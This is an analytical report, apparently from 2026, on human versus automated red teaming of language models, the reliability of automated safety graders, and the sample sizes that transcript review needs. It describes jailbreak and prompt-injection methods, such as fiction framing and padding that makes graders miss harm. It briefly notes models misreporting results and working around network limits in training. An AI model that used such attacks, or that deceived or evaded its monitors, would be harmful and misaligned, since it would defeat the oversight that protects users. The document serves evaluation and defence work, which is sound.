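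Studies also calculate success rates differently. In a 2025 competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and just over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. Wallace and colleagues, in their work on OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red, report the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The same attacker could therefore have a success rate of 3% by the first measure and 95% by the second.

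Anvil's first success took 435 requests and the experts' took 102,200, a ratio of 235, but a first success can come early by luck. A more reliable comparison is that by the time Anvil had sent 102,200 requests, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. In this test, Anvil found serious failures sooner and on more tasks than the experts did, but the worst leaks on each side were about equally severe.

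Comparing the severity of the failures that people and software find requires a common scale. Anthropic points out that jailbreaks range from unlocking minor bad behaviour to making a model much more dangerous, and that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe the difference. It proposed a framework and invited criticism. Until there is a shared one, a company's statement that its software found "more severe" failures holds only on that company's scale.

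Novelty is even harder, because a finding is only new relative to what somebody already knew. An attacker can succeed often but find very little that is new, as DeepMind's question-writing model did in 2022. To avoid this, OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it, so a trick no longer earned a reward once it stopped working.

### How people lost their lead

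As recently as October 2025, leading researchers considered people the best attackers. Most of the evidence came from comparing people with fairly weak automated attackers.

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, published one of the clearest examples of people finding failures that automated attacks had missed. Their human red teamers succeeded on more than 70% of a standard set of harmful requests against defences whose reported failure rates under automated attack were below 10%. But the people could hold a conversation over several messages, while each automated attack was a single message, so the study couldn't separate the effect of human ingenuity from that of a longer conversation. Current automated attackers can also hold long conversations.

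HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public test of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025, in which 339 researchers had more than 300,000 chats with a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet over eight days. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal, nearly universal or multiple jailbreaks. Anthropic said the classifiers filtered "the overwhelming majority of jailbreaks", which is compatible with the result because a defence can stop nearly every attempt and still be beaten by a few skilled teams. The challenge is good evidence that a large crowd can find rare, serious failures. It included no automated attackers for comparison, so whether software could have found the same failures in 2025 is unknown. The 2026 comparison is now a better guide to what software can do against newer classifiers.

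Automated attacks had already outperformed manual ones in a 2025 study by Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, which analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Across 30 challenges, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and because users chose their own approach, those who did may simply have been more skilled. They also wrote or adapted the software themselves, so the study is better evidence for skilled people with tools than for software alone. Anthropic's comparison left out the combination of skilled people and tools.

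*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of whose inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Software that adapted its attacks to each defence achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. In an online competition held for the study, with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

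Human attackers look indispensable when compared with the fixed attacks, but much less so when compared with the adaptive search. On two of the defences, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. People produced 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. These counts can't be ranked against the percentages, because they depend on how many people took part and how long they kept going after their first success.

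Nasr and colleagues nevertheless called human red teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, and found automated methods slow, expensive and unreliable. They contrasted image recognition, where simple algorithms had long been better than people at fooling models, with ordinary computer security, where people had devised most of the best attacks with some help from software. Language models looked more like computer security at the time.

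That changed within a year. GPT-Red is an automated attacker that specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a later Gray Swan competition, held at the end of 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human red teamers with a single attempt. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios, even though it was trained on different goals and environments. The researchers caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything.

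To get this result, OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Anvil, by contrast, gets most of its ability from Claude. It completed 118 of 124 hacking tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated attacker completed 75 on a similar budget. Anvil succeeds more often when the underlying Claude model is stronger. If this continues, automated attackers will improve with each new model, whereas a bug bounty improves only if it attracts better people or more of their time.

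### Where people may still be needed

The best argument for keeping people involved is that someone has to decide what counts as an attack. In GPT-Red's training, the attacker could change only one tool result or a limited set of unprotected files, and automatic checks gave no reward for any attack that broke the scenario's rules. Such limits are necessary because an attacker model may otherwise earn reward by changing things no real adversary could reach. But if the people who set the limits overlook a realistic route, the model won't learn to try it, however much computing power it has.

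People have found things that nobody planned to test, such as GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices. Software has also turned up surprises, such as the network workarounds in Claude Mythos Preview's training. So the evidence doesn't support leaving the search for new dangers to people alone. It is also weak evidence about whether people or software are better at that search, because the comparisons between them all set the target in advance.

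Specialist knowledge seems to help attackers less than one might expect. Two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests testing the hacking safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Government specialists have had more success, and Anthropic says American and British government testers made more sophisticated discoveries after it gave them deeper access, including to early versions of its safeguards and to unprotected models. But this is mainly an argument for giving testers more access, which also helps Anvil. Experts' knowledge can also be built into software over time, which was one of Anthropic's aims when it began working with biosecurity experts in 2023.

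Expertise is more clearly useful for deciding whether a successful attack produced anything dangerous. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that takes new goals in plain language, with software to judge whether it has achieved them. The paper says that human evaluation would have been preferable, and that for some goals only a specialist could tell whether the output was really harmful. Another approach is to combine the verdicts of several models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests, counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. This should remove many false alarms, but all five could still label a recipe dangerous when it would not work.

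The problem gets worse as attackers get better. An attacker that makes thousands of attempts to raise a severity score will find some answers that are dangerous and others that merely score well. Anthropic didn't say in its October announcement whether biologists checked Anvil's winning jailbreaks. Having two biologists each spend an hour on the best answer in each of the 24 pairs would take 48 hours in total, about a ninth of the time that participants spent on the single bounty described above. Nasr and colleagues did a similar check, manually verifying all their attacks to make sure that none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

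But experts won't always agree. When Anthropic had specialists examine Claude 3.7 Sonnet's biological knowledge in 2025, some saw improvements in parts of weapons development, while others were more struck by the model's critical errors. If two biologists disagreed about a jailbreak, the developer would at least learn that the jailbreak's severity score is uncertain.

People can plausibly find failures involving culture and language that automated attackers miss, but this is almost untested. Whether a message would humiliate someone or inflame a local conflict can depend on knowledge that is rarely written down. The main comparisons between people and automated attackers cover weapons, hacking, leaked reasoning and agents that break their rules, where this kind of knowledge probably matters little. The general-purpose attacker from 2026 had no specific training or evaluation for languages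 other than English. Language models can write in many languages, so judging the replies may be harder than producing the attacks. A developer would learn a lot by having local reviewers and an automated grader rate the same replies.

Real use provides some evidence that automated attacks are a reasonable stand-in for human ones. While Anthropic was using Anvil to improve the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning, the success rate of real attempts to extract that reasoning fell from 33.8% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5, according to 智东西. Anthropic changed other protections over the same period, so the declines can't be attributed entirely to Anvil. Still, if Anvil's attacks had little in common with those of real users, the classifiers could have become much better at resisting Anvil without stopping more real attempts.

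Testers outside Anthropic can't easily use the same method. When Anthropic left the usual safeguards on for the attacking Claude model, the safeguards blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Outside testers therefore need a model without those safeguards to repeat the work, and only Anthropic can grant that access for a strong Claude model. Testers without it have to use weaker models or rely more on human red teamers.

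## How far can an automated grader be trusted?

A developer can trust an automated grader about as far as people have checked it on the kind of output it is grading. Graders that closely match human labels in one test can do badly when the attack, the writing style or the model changes. Their errors then carry over into figures based on their grades, such as an attacker's success rate or the number of flags a new model receives.

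A language-model grader receives the original request, the answer or full transcript, and a rubric that defines each label. It returns either a label or a score, for which someone has to choose a cutoff. The grader can be a general-purpose model or a smaller one trained specifically to recognise harmful content, such as Meta's Llama Guard.

### Measuring a grader's errors

To check a grader, people label a sample of the outputs it has graded, without seeing its verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the miss rate is the share it misses. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, and those it flags are false alarms.

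In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured these errors for four common safety graders on 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful. They then had another model rewrite the answers as stories. In a separate test, they added harmless text before and after each answer. Neither change removed the harmful content.

| Grader | False alarms, original answers | Misses, original answers | Misses, answers as stories | Misses, harmless text added |
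|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

With only 50 harmful answers, a 2% miss rate is one missed answer, but the changes are still large. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four on the original answers, yet it missed every harmful answer when there was harmless text around it.

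When failures are rare, an automated grader can agree with human reviewers on almost every response and still miss every failure. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a grader and the researchers gave the same label to 102 of 105 responses (97%). The grader labelled every response as faithful, including the three in which the researchers found inaccuracies, so its sensitivity to inaccuracies was zero.

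Cohen's kappa, a two-rater relative of the measure used in the 2022 crowdworker study, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A grader that always answers "faithful" would match the researchers 102 times out of 105. Its agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. Percent agreement and kappa can also rank results differently. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which used 100 mental-health conversations, a grader agreed with one expert 86.8% of the time and with another 80.0%, but kappa was lower for the first expert (0.33) than for the second (0.39).

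Kappa counts misses and false alarms together, but a developer usually cares more about one than the other. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) therefore set two requirements for graders that decide whether an AI agent has lied. Kappa had to be at least 0.70, and people could reject at most 15% of the lies the grader reported. A grader had to meet both requirements on 30 examples used for development and again on 30 others that people labelled only after the grading prompt was final. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. However, neither requirement directly limits misses, and the sets are so small that changing a few labels could change which graders pass.

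### New attacks, styles and models

The rewritten stories matter because many jailbreaks ask for harmful information as fiction. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) gave eight graders the same 900 answers. A small open model had produced them in response to 100 harmful requests, each disguised in nine ways. The graders labelled each answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish, and the share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the grader.

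Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small graders, labelled none of a second model's answers as compliant. Its labels still matched those of a stronger reference grader 78% of the time (kappa 0.45), mostly because both identified plain refusals. The rubric described evasive answers as ones that retreat into fiction or general education without harmful detail. The small graders seem to have labelled fictional answers as evasive even when they contained harmful detail.

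Large developers can grade with much stronger models, so they are less likely to have this exact problem. But the five stronger graders also disagreed on the first set of answers, giving compliance rates from 12.2% to 24.8%. Human labels on a sample of that set implied a compliance rate of 27.1%, compared with 16.5% for the reference grader on the same answers. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a grader used each label. This takes no extra work and would expose a grader that never uses a label it should, but not one that misses half of the failures.

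Graders can also flag many harmless answers as harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 answers that an automated grader had flagged as harmful after attacks on four open models, and judged only 1,437 of them (about 22%) to be harmful. The researchers then tested four other graders on a balanced selection of these answers, and on average they did only slightly better than a coin flip. One grader's accuracy on answers to undisguised harmful requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

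This is a harsher test than ordinary grading because people labeled only flagged answers, which excluded the plain refusals that any grader would get right. It also means the study can't show how many harmful answers the first grader missed. The graders are also fairly old now. But the result is a fair warning about automated red teaming, where an attacker makes many attempts and keeps the ones that score well. If a grader wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless answers, there is a 63% chance of at least one false "success" in 1,000 harmless answers.

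Using several graders helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. One of the four graders was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% on answers the other three had all misjudged. This weakens the case for rules such as requiring four of five judge models to agree, though stronger models from different companies may share fewer mistakes.

When leading models grade medical answers, they err mostly on the lenient side. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four of them with human labels, including those of two clinicians, on 50 answers to medical questions. GPT-5.5 passed 16 answers labeled inappropriate and rejected only one labeled appropriate. The other three models also erred mainly on the lenient side. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three leading models with a psychologist on mental-health conversations and found none of them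 reliable enough to grade safety.

These studies suggest that whether a grader overcounts or undercounts failures depends on the test. Attackers who search for high scores end up selecting responses that the grader wrongly marks as failures, while in tests of professional judgement the grader tends to miss real ones. A developer who knows only that a grader is "90% accurate" can't tell whether the reported failure rate is too high or too low.

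Automated graders do better when they have something specific to look for. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 received a summary of the unsafe answer to each question and decided whether the tested model had given that answer. It agreed with two human annotators on 95% and 96% of 100 examples, and the annotators agreed with each other on 97%.

An automated grader can agree with people on average and still be unreliable under particular conditions. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), people rated 300 answers without knowing which model or condition produced them. The main grader agreed with them on 94.8% of the 97 answers that had a stored verdict. But in one control condition, the grader estimated attack success at 32.3%, far higher than the human raters did.

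An automated grader's reliability may also depend on the language of the answers. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human annotators on a 5% sample of answers in South Asian languages. Agreement varied less by language (kappa from 0.63 for Gujarati to 0.69 for Hindi) than by type of prompt (from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions).

### People disagree about the labels too

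All of these error rates are calculated as if human labels were correct, but people often disagree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), several people rated the harmfulness of prompts that a strong grader had misclassified, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.55. On Bin Safi's less selectively chosen answers, kappa between pairs of people was 0.80 for one model and 0.70 for the other, though each figure comes from only about 40 answers.

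Models can be more consistent than people. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human annotators with three leading models on whether a user had harmful intent. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed among themselves on 301 of every 1,000 conversations and the models on 84. For harassment, the figures were 43 and 38. The models were more consistent partly because they reread the full definitions for every conversation. But three models can also agree on a wrong answer, and their consistency depends on the material. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the examples in another safety dataset.

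Some disagreements come from gaps in the rubric. For example, if a user asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it, the answer could count as a refusal or an evasion. Bin Safi had to rule on such answers after labelling had begun. This ruling and two other clean-up steps raised the share of non-refusals in one grader's labels from 42.3% to 58.7%, although the answers hadn't changed.

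Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating and concluding that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that Claude Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code. Validating the grader against the first reading would have counted correct flags as false alarms.

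Small errors by human labellers distort a grader's measured performance most when failures are rare. Suppose a sample of 1,000 transcripts contains 25 real failures, and a perfect grader flags only those 25. If the human labeller finds all 25 but also wrongly marks 2% of the harmless transcripts as failures, that adds about 20 more. The grader now seems to have caught only 25 of 45 failures, a sensitivity of 56%. A second person would catch most such mistakes by rereading every transcript on which the grader and the first person disagree, which in this example is only about 20 transcripts.

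### Expert judgement of safety research

Deciding which safety research is worth doing is harder than deciding whether an answer is harmful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts.

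The human figure took a lot of work to reach. In a study by Baig and colleagues, ten safety researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, spending about six minutes on each in the first round. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion. From this group, the benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals whose scores also differed by at least two points out of five, which raised the estimate to 77%.

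So the 77% figure is for experts judging pairs chosen for being clear. On an ordinary pair of proposals, one expert's first opinion is a poor predictor of what another would think. The 77% is also a rough estimate. A more usual measure, which uses only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and no other model was clearly better than chance. The models also had identifiable biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite the rubric's instruction not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.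 If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs.

Baig and colleagues take the 69% as a sign that future models could close the gap. But general ability doesn't seem to be enough, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion, which seems fair given the six minutes per proposal. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, and nobody ran the proposed studies to see which were useful. Still, most models scored so close to chance that a developer has good reason to let people decide which risks to test for.

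### Correcting a failure rate for the grader's errors

If a developer knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the share of transcripts the grader flags for the grader's errors. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the method for language-model graders.

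Flagged transcripts are of two kinds. Some are real failures that the grader caught, and their share of all transcripts is sensitivity × true rate. The others are false alarms, and their share is (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Adding the two gives the flagged rate, and solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% flags 3% of transcripts. The true rate is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.79, or about 2.5%. If the specificity is really 97%, the numerator becomes 0.03 + 0.97 − 1 = 0, so the estimated true rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

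A small human-labelled sample isn't enough to distinguish these cases. If people check 100 harmless transcripts and find that the grader wrongly flagged two, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. With sensitivity fixed at 80%, the corrected failure rate could be from zero to about 3.5%.

Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because it can only be measured on real failures. If 2.5% of transcripts are real failures, a random sample of 200 would contain about five. If the grader caught four of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 28% and 99%.

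*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, shows the same problem in real data. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 164 labelled pairs of review comments to see whether it could tell when both comments made the same point. It recognised 61 of the 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, a false-alarm rate of about 3.2%. Whenever GPT-5.4 reported matches in less than 3.2% of pairs, the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%.

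The correction is least useful with the worst graders. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J², where J is the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1. Halving J therefore makes the confidence interval about twice as wide. The formula also can't reveal missed defects when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents that handle customer transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In one batch, the grader reported no defects and the formula also gave zero, although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

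A grader's error rates measured on one model can mislead when a developer applies them to another. Suppose an old model fails 2% of the time and a new one 3%, but the new model's failures are subtler, so the grader catches 40% of them instead of 80%. If the grader also wrongly flags 1% of the transcripts without failures from each model, it flags about 2.6% of the old model's transcripts and 2.2% of the new one's. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on the old model gives estimated failure rates of 2% for the old model and about 1.5% for the new one, so the new model looks better even though it fails more often. The drop in flags from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could be partly misleading for this reason.

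However, rates that aren't corrected for the grader's errors are no more reliable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With this grader, a model would score 30% if all its answers were wrong and 90% if they were all right.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

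Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. In a safety evaluation, people measure the grader's average error on a random sample and subtract it from the grader's overall result.

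Suppose the grader labels 100,000 transcripts and flags 3% as failures. People then label a random 1,000 of the 100,000 and find 25 real failures. The grader caught 20 of these, missed five and wrongly flagged ten others, so it overcounted by five per 1,000, or 0.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 3% gives an estimated failure rate of 2.5%.

Using the grader saves reviewers time because it reduces the uncertainty in the estimate. The 1,000 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 2.5%, but with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 3.5%. Adding the machine labels narrows the interval to about 1.7% to 3.3%. To get the same precision without the grader, people would have to label about 1,600 transcripts. At five minutes each, the 600 extra transcripts would take 50 hours to read.

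This simple version can also make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone would. That would happen in the example if the grader had a specificity of 97%, because it would raise about 29 false alarms per 1,000 transcripts instead of ten, and its errors would vary too much. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the machine labels less weight when they match the human ones poorly. In the original example, it would make the estimate from 1,000 human labels as precise as one from about 2,100 human labels alone.

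With the best weighting and plenty of machine labels, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between human and machine labels. The grader above would save about 52%. A grader that catches only a fifth of failures, with the same specificity and failure rate, would save about 6%. The method also saves little on matters of taste. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better. If each answer wins about half the time and there are no ties, that agreement would save only about 13%.

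The human labels must come from a random sample because the method works only if the grader's errors in the sample are typical of its errors everywhere. If people had read only flagged transcripts in the example, they would have found that two thirds were real failures and estimated a failure rate of 2%, without seeing any of the failures that the grader missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects its success rates by checking only flagged transcripts, which removes false alarms but can't add back misses.

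The developer can sample some transcripts more heavily than others, as long as it knows each one's chance of selection. People could read 500 of the 3,000 flagged transcripts and 500 of the 97,000 others, and count each missed failure in the second group as 194. They would expect to find only two or three missed failures, so the estimate would be very rough. Most versions of the method assume that earlier results don't influence which transcripts people label next. Reviewers who follow a hunch from one transcript to similar ones may find more failures, but to estimate how common those failures are, they need either one of the newer versions designed for this or a separate random sample.

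## How many transcripts must people read?

To claim with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in N runs, people have to read about 3N randomly chosen transcripts and find no failures. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours to read, or more than six weeks for a team of ten. Software can greatly reduce the reading, but every method adds assumptions that somebody has to check.

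### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its runs, and a person reads n transcripts picked at random. Each transcript has a chance of 1 − p of containing no failure, so the chance that all n contain none is (1 − p)^n. This gives:

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model fails on average once in 10,000 runs, someone who reads 10,000 transcripts has only a 63% chance of seeing a failure.

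If reviewers find no failures in n transcripts, the failure rate p could still be above zero. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not rejected satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the highest plausible rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

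| Failure rate to rule out | Clean transcripts needed | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

The last row is about 125 years of full-time work for one person.

These numbers assume that people find no failures. If they find one, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 47,000 transcripts to support the same claim that the failure rate is less than 1 in 10,000. If the developer then retrains the model to fix the failure, the count starts again, because the old transcripts came from a different model. Using 99% confidence instead of 95% also requires more transcripts, because it raises the limit for zero failures from 3/n to 4.6/n.

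### Related transcripts and imperfect readers

The formula assumes that transcripts are independent, but testers often run the same scenario many times. Suppose 30,000 transcripts come from 300 scenarios, each run 100 times. If the scenario completely determines whether the model fails, repeating it adds no information, and finding no failures shows only that fewer than about 1% of such scenarios cause them.

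Usually the truth is somewhere in between. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the sample size by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of transcripts per scenario, and r measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical outcomes). Even if r is 0.05, 100 runs per scenario give a design effect of about 6. The 30,000 transcripts then provide only as much information as about 5,000 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 1,700. The easiest remedy is to write more scenarios and run each one fewer times. Anthropic's main audit of Mythos Preview did this well, covering about 1,150 scenarios and running each only twice.

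Readers also miss some failures. If a reader recognises a share s of the failures they see, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(s × n). A reader who catches 80% would need to read 37,500 clean transcripts to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would take 3,125 hours.

Having a second person read the same transcripts is an inefficient way to make up for missed failures. Two people who each catch 80% of failures, and whose misses are independent, would together catch 96%. They would need only 31,250 transcripts, but both would have to read every one, which would take about 5,200 hours in total. The developer would do better to have the second person read different transcripts. It would still need some transcripts read twice to estimate s, and reading more transcripts can't make up for a kind of failure that no reader recognises.

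### Checking what the software did not flag

Most developers use software to sort the transcripts by apparent concern, and people read mainly those it flags. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that software can screen far more transcripts than any staff could. However, it is hard to know which concerning transcripts the software missed.

Suppose software screens 100,000 transcripts and flags 500. People read all 500, which takes about 42 hours, and confirm that 400 are real failures. They then read a random sample of 300 from the other 99,500, which takes another 25 hours, and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still be failures. That is nearly 1,000 missed cases, so the software may have caught every failure or only 400 of about 1,400.

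Reading 3,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a failure would lower the upper limit on missed failures to about 100. The developer could then say that the software had caught at least 80% of the failures, compared with at least 29% after the smaller sample. The reading would take 250 hours, six times as long as reading everything the software flagged.

If the 300 transcripts do include one failure, the best estimate is about 330 missed failures, but anything from about eight to 1,800 is plausible. The developer should probably read that transcript closely before reading more at random. If the software missed the failure for an obvious reason, such as an unusual language, the developer can fix the software and screen all 100,000 transcripts again.

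Reading transcripts at random is an impractical way to show that the software missed no failures. If one dangerous transcript is hidden among the 99,500, a person has to read 95% of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. When a single failure would be a catastrophe, the developer has to rely on the software to find it, and people's time is better spent testing and improving the software's ability to do so.

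### Reading more where failures are likely

Some unflagged transcripts are more suspicious than others. Suppose the software gives each one a score, and 9,500 of the 99,500 fall just below the cutoff for a flag, while the other 90,000 score low. A simple random sample of 3,000 would include only about 290 from the group near the cutoff. With stratified sampling, the developer decides how many to read from each group, say 1,500, and scales up each group's results separately.

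If 1% of the doubtful transcripts and 0.01% of the others are failures, there are about 104 missed failures. In 250 hours of reading, reviewers would find about three of them with the simple random sample and about 15 with the stratified one. Stratifying would also cut the typical error in the estimated total from about 60 to a little over 30.

An equal split is close to ideal here. The standard rule is to sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome. For rare failures, the standard deviation is about the square root of the failure rate. That gives weights of 9,500 × √0.01 = 950 for the doubtful group and 90,000 × √0.0001 = 900 for the other. The developer has to guess the failure rates beforehand, but a small pilot sample can help.

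But stratified sampling can weaken the guarantee from a clean result. If people read 1,500 transcripts from the low-scoring group and find no failures, that group could still contain about 180. The simple random sample, if clean, would have limited the total to about 100. Sampling the doubtful group heavily is therefore better for finding failures and estimating their number, while simple random sampling is better for a developer that expects to find none and wants the lowest upper limit on failures.

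A developer can also group transcripts by how much harm a failure would do. It could then read more of the transcripts in which the model had access to real computers or payment systems, even if the software gave them low scores. The developer still has to read some transcripts from every group, or it will have no evidence about the groups it skipped.

### Anthropic's review of 133 million contractor exchanges

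In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a case in which almost all of the review depended on triage. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

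Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading unflagged transcripts, so this conclusion seems to depend on how well Sonnet 5 could recognise misuse.

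Staff read all 62, so there is no sampling error, and the only question is whether they judged them correctly. In the red-teaming group, they read 30 of 378 transcripts and found no bad ones, but the rest could still include about 35. Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. They would have been hard to spot, because requests for dangerous biology look normal in a red-teaming exercise. Reading the other 348 transcripts at five minutes each would have taken 29 hours, which seems worthwhile to settle the question.

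A random sample of the unflagged exchanges would have done little to rule out a few dangerous conversations. If people had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, up to 133,000 could still have been harmful. Lowering that limit to 100 would have meant reading about four million exchanges, which would take more than 66,000 hours at a minute each. A few hundred would still have been worth reading to check for gross errors, such as a screening prompt that failed in some languages.

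The 62 flagged transcripts are also evidence about the unflagged ones, provided that Sonnet 5's miss rate is known. Suppose it flags half of all seriously harmful conversations. If contractors had held five such conversations outside the red-teaming exercises, the chance that it missed all five would be only about 3%, so finding none among the 62 is good evidence that there were fewer than five. If it flags only a tenth, the same result is compatible with as many as 28. Anthropic could have estimated the miss rate from its red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately asked for harmful biology.

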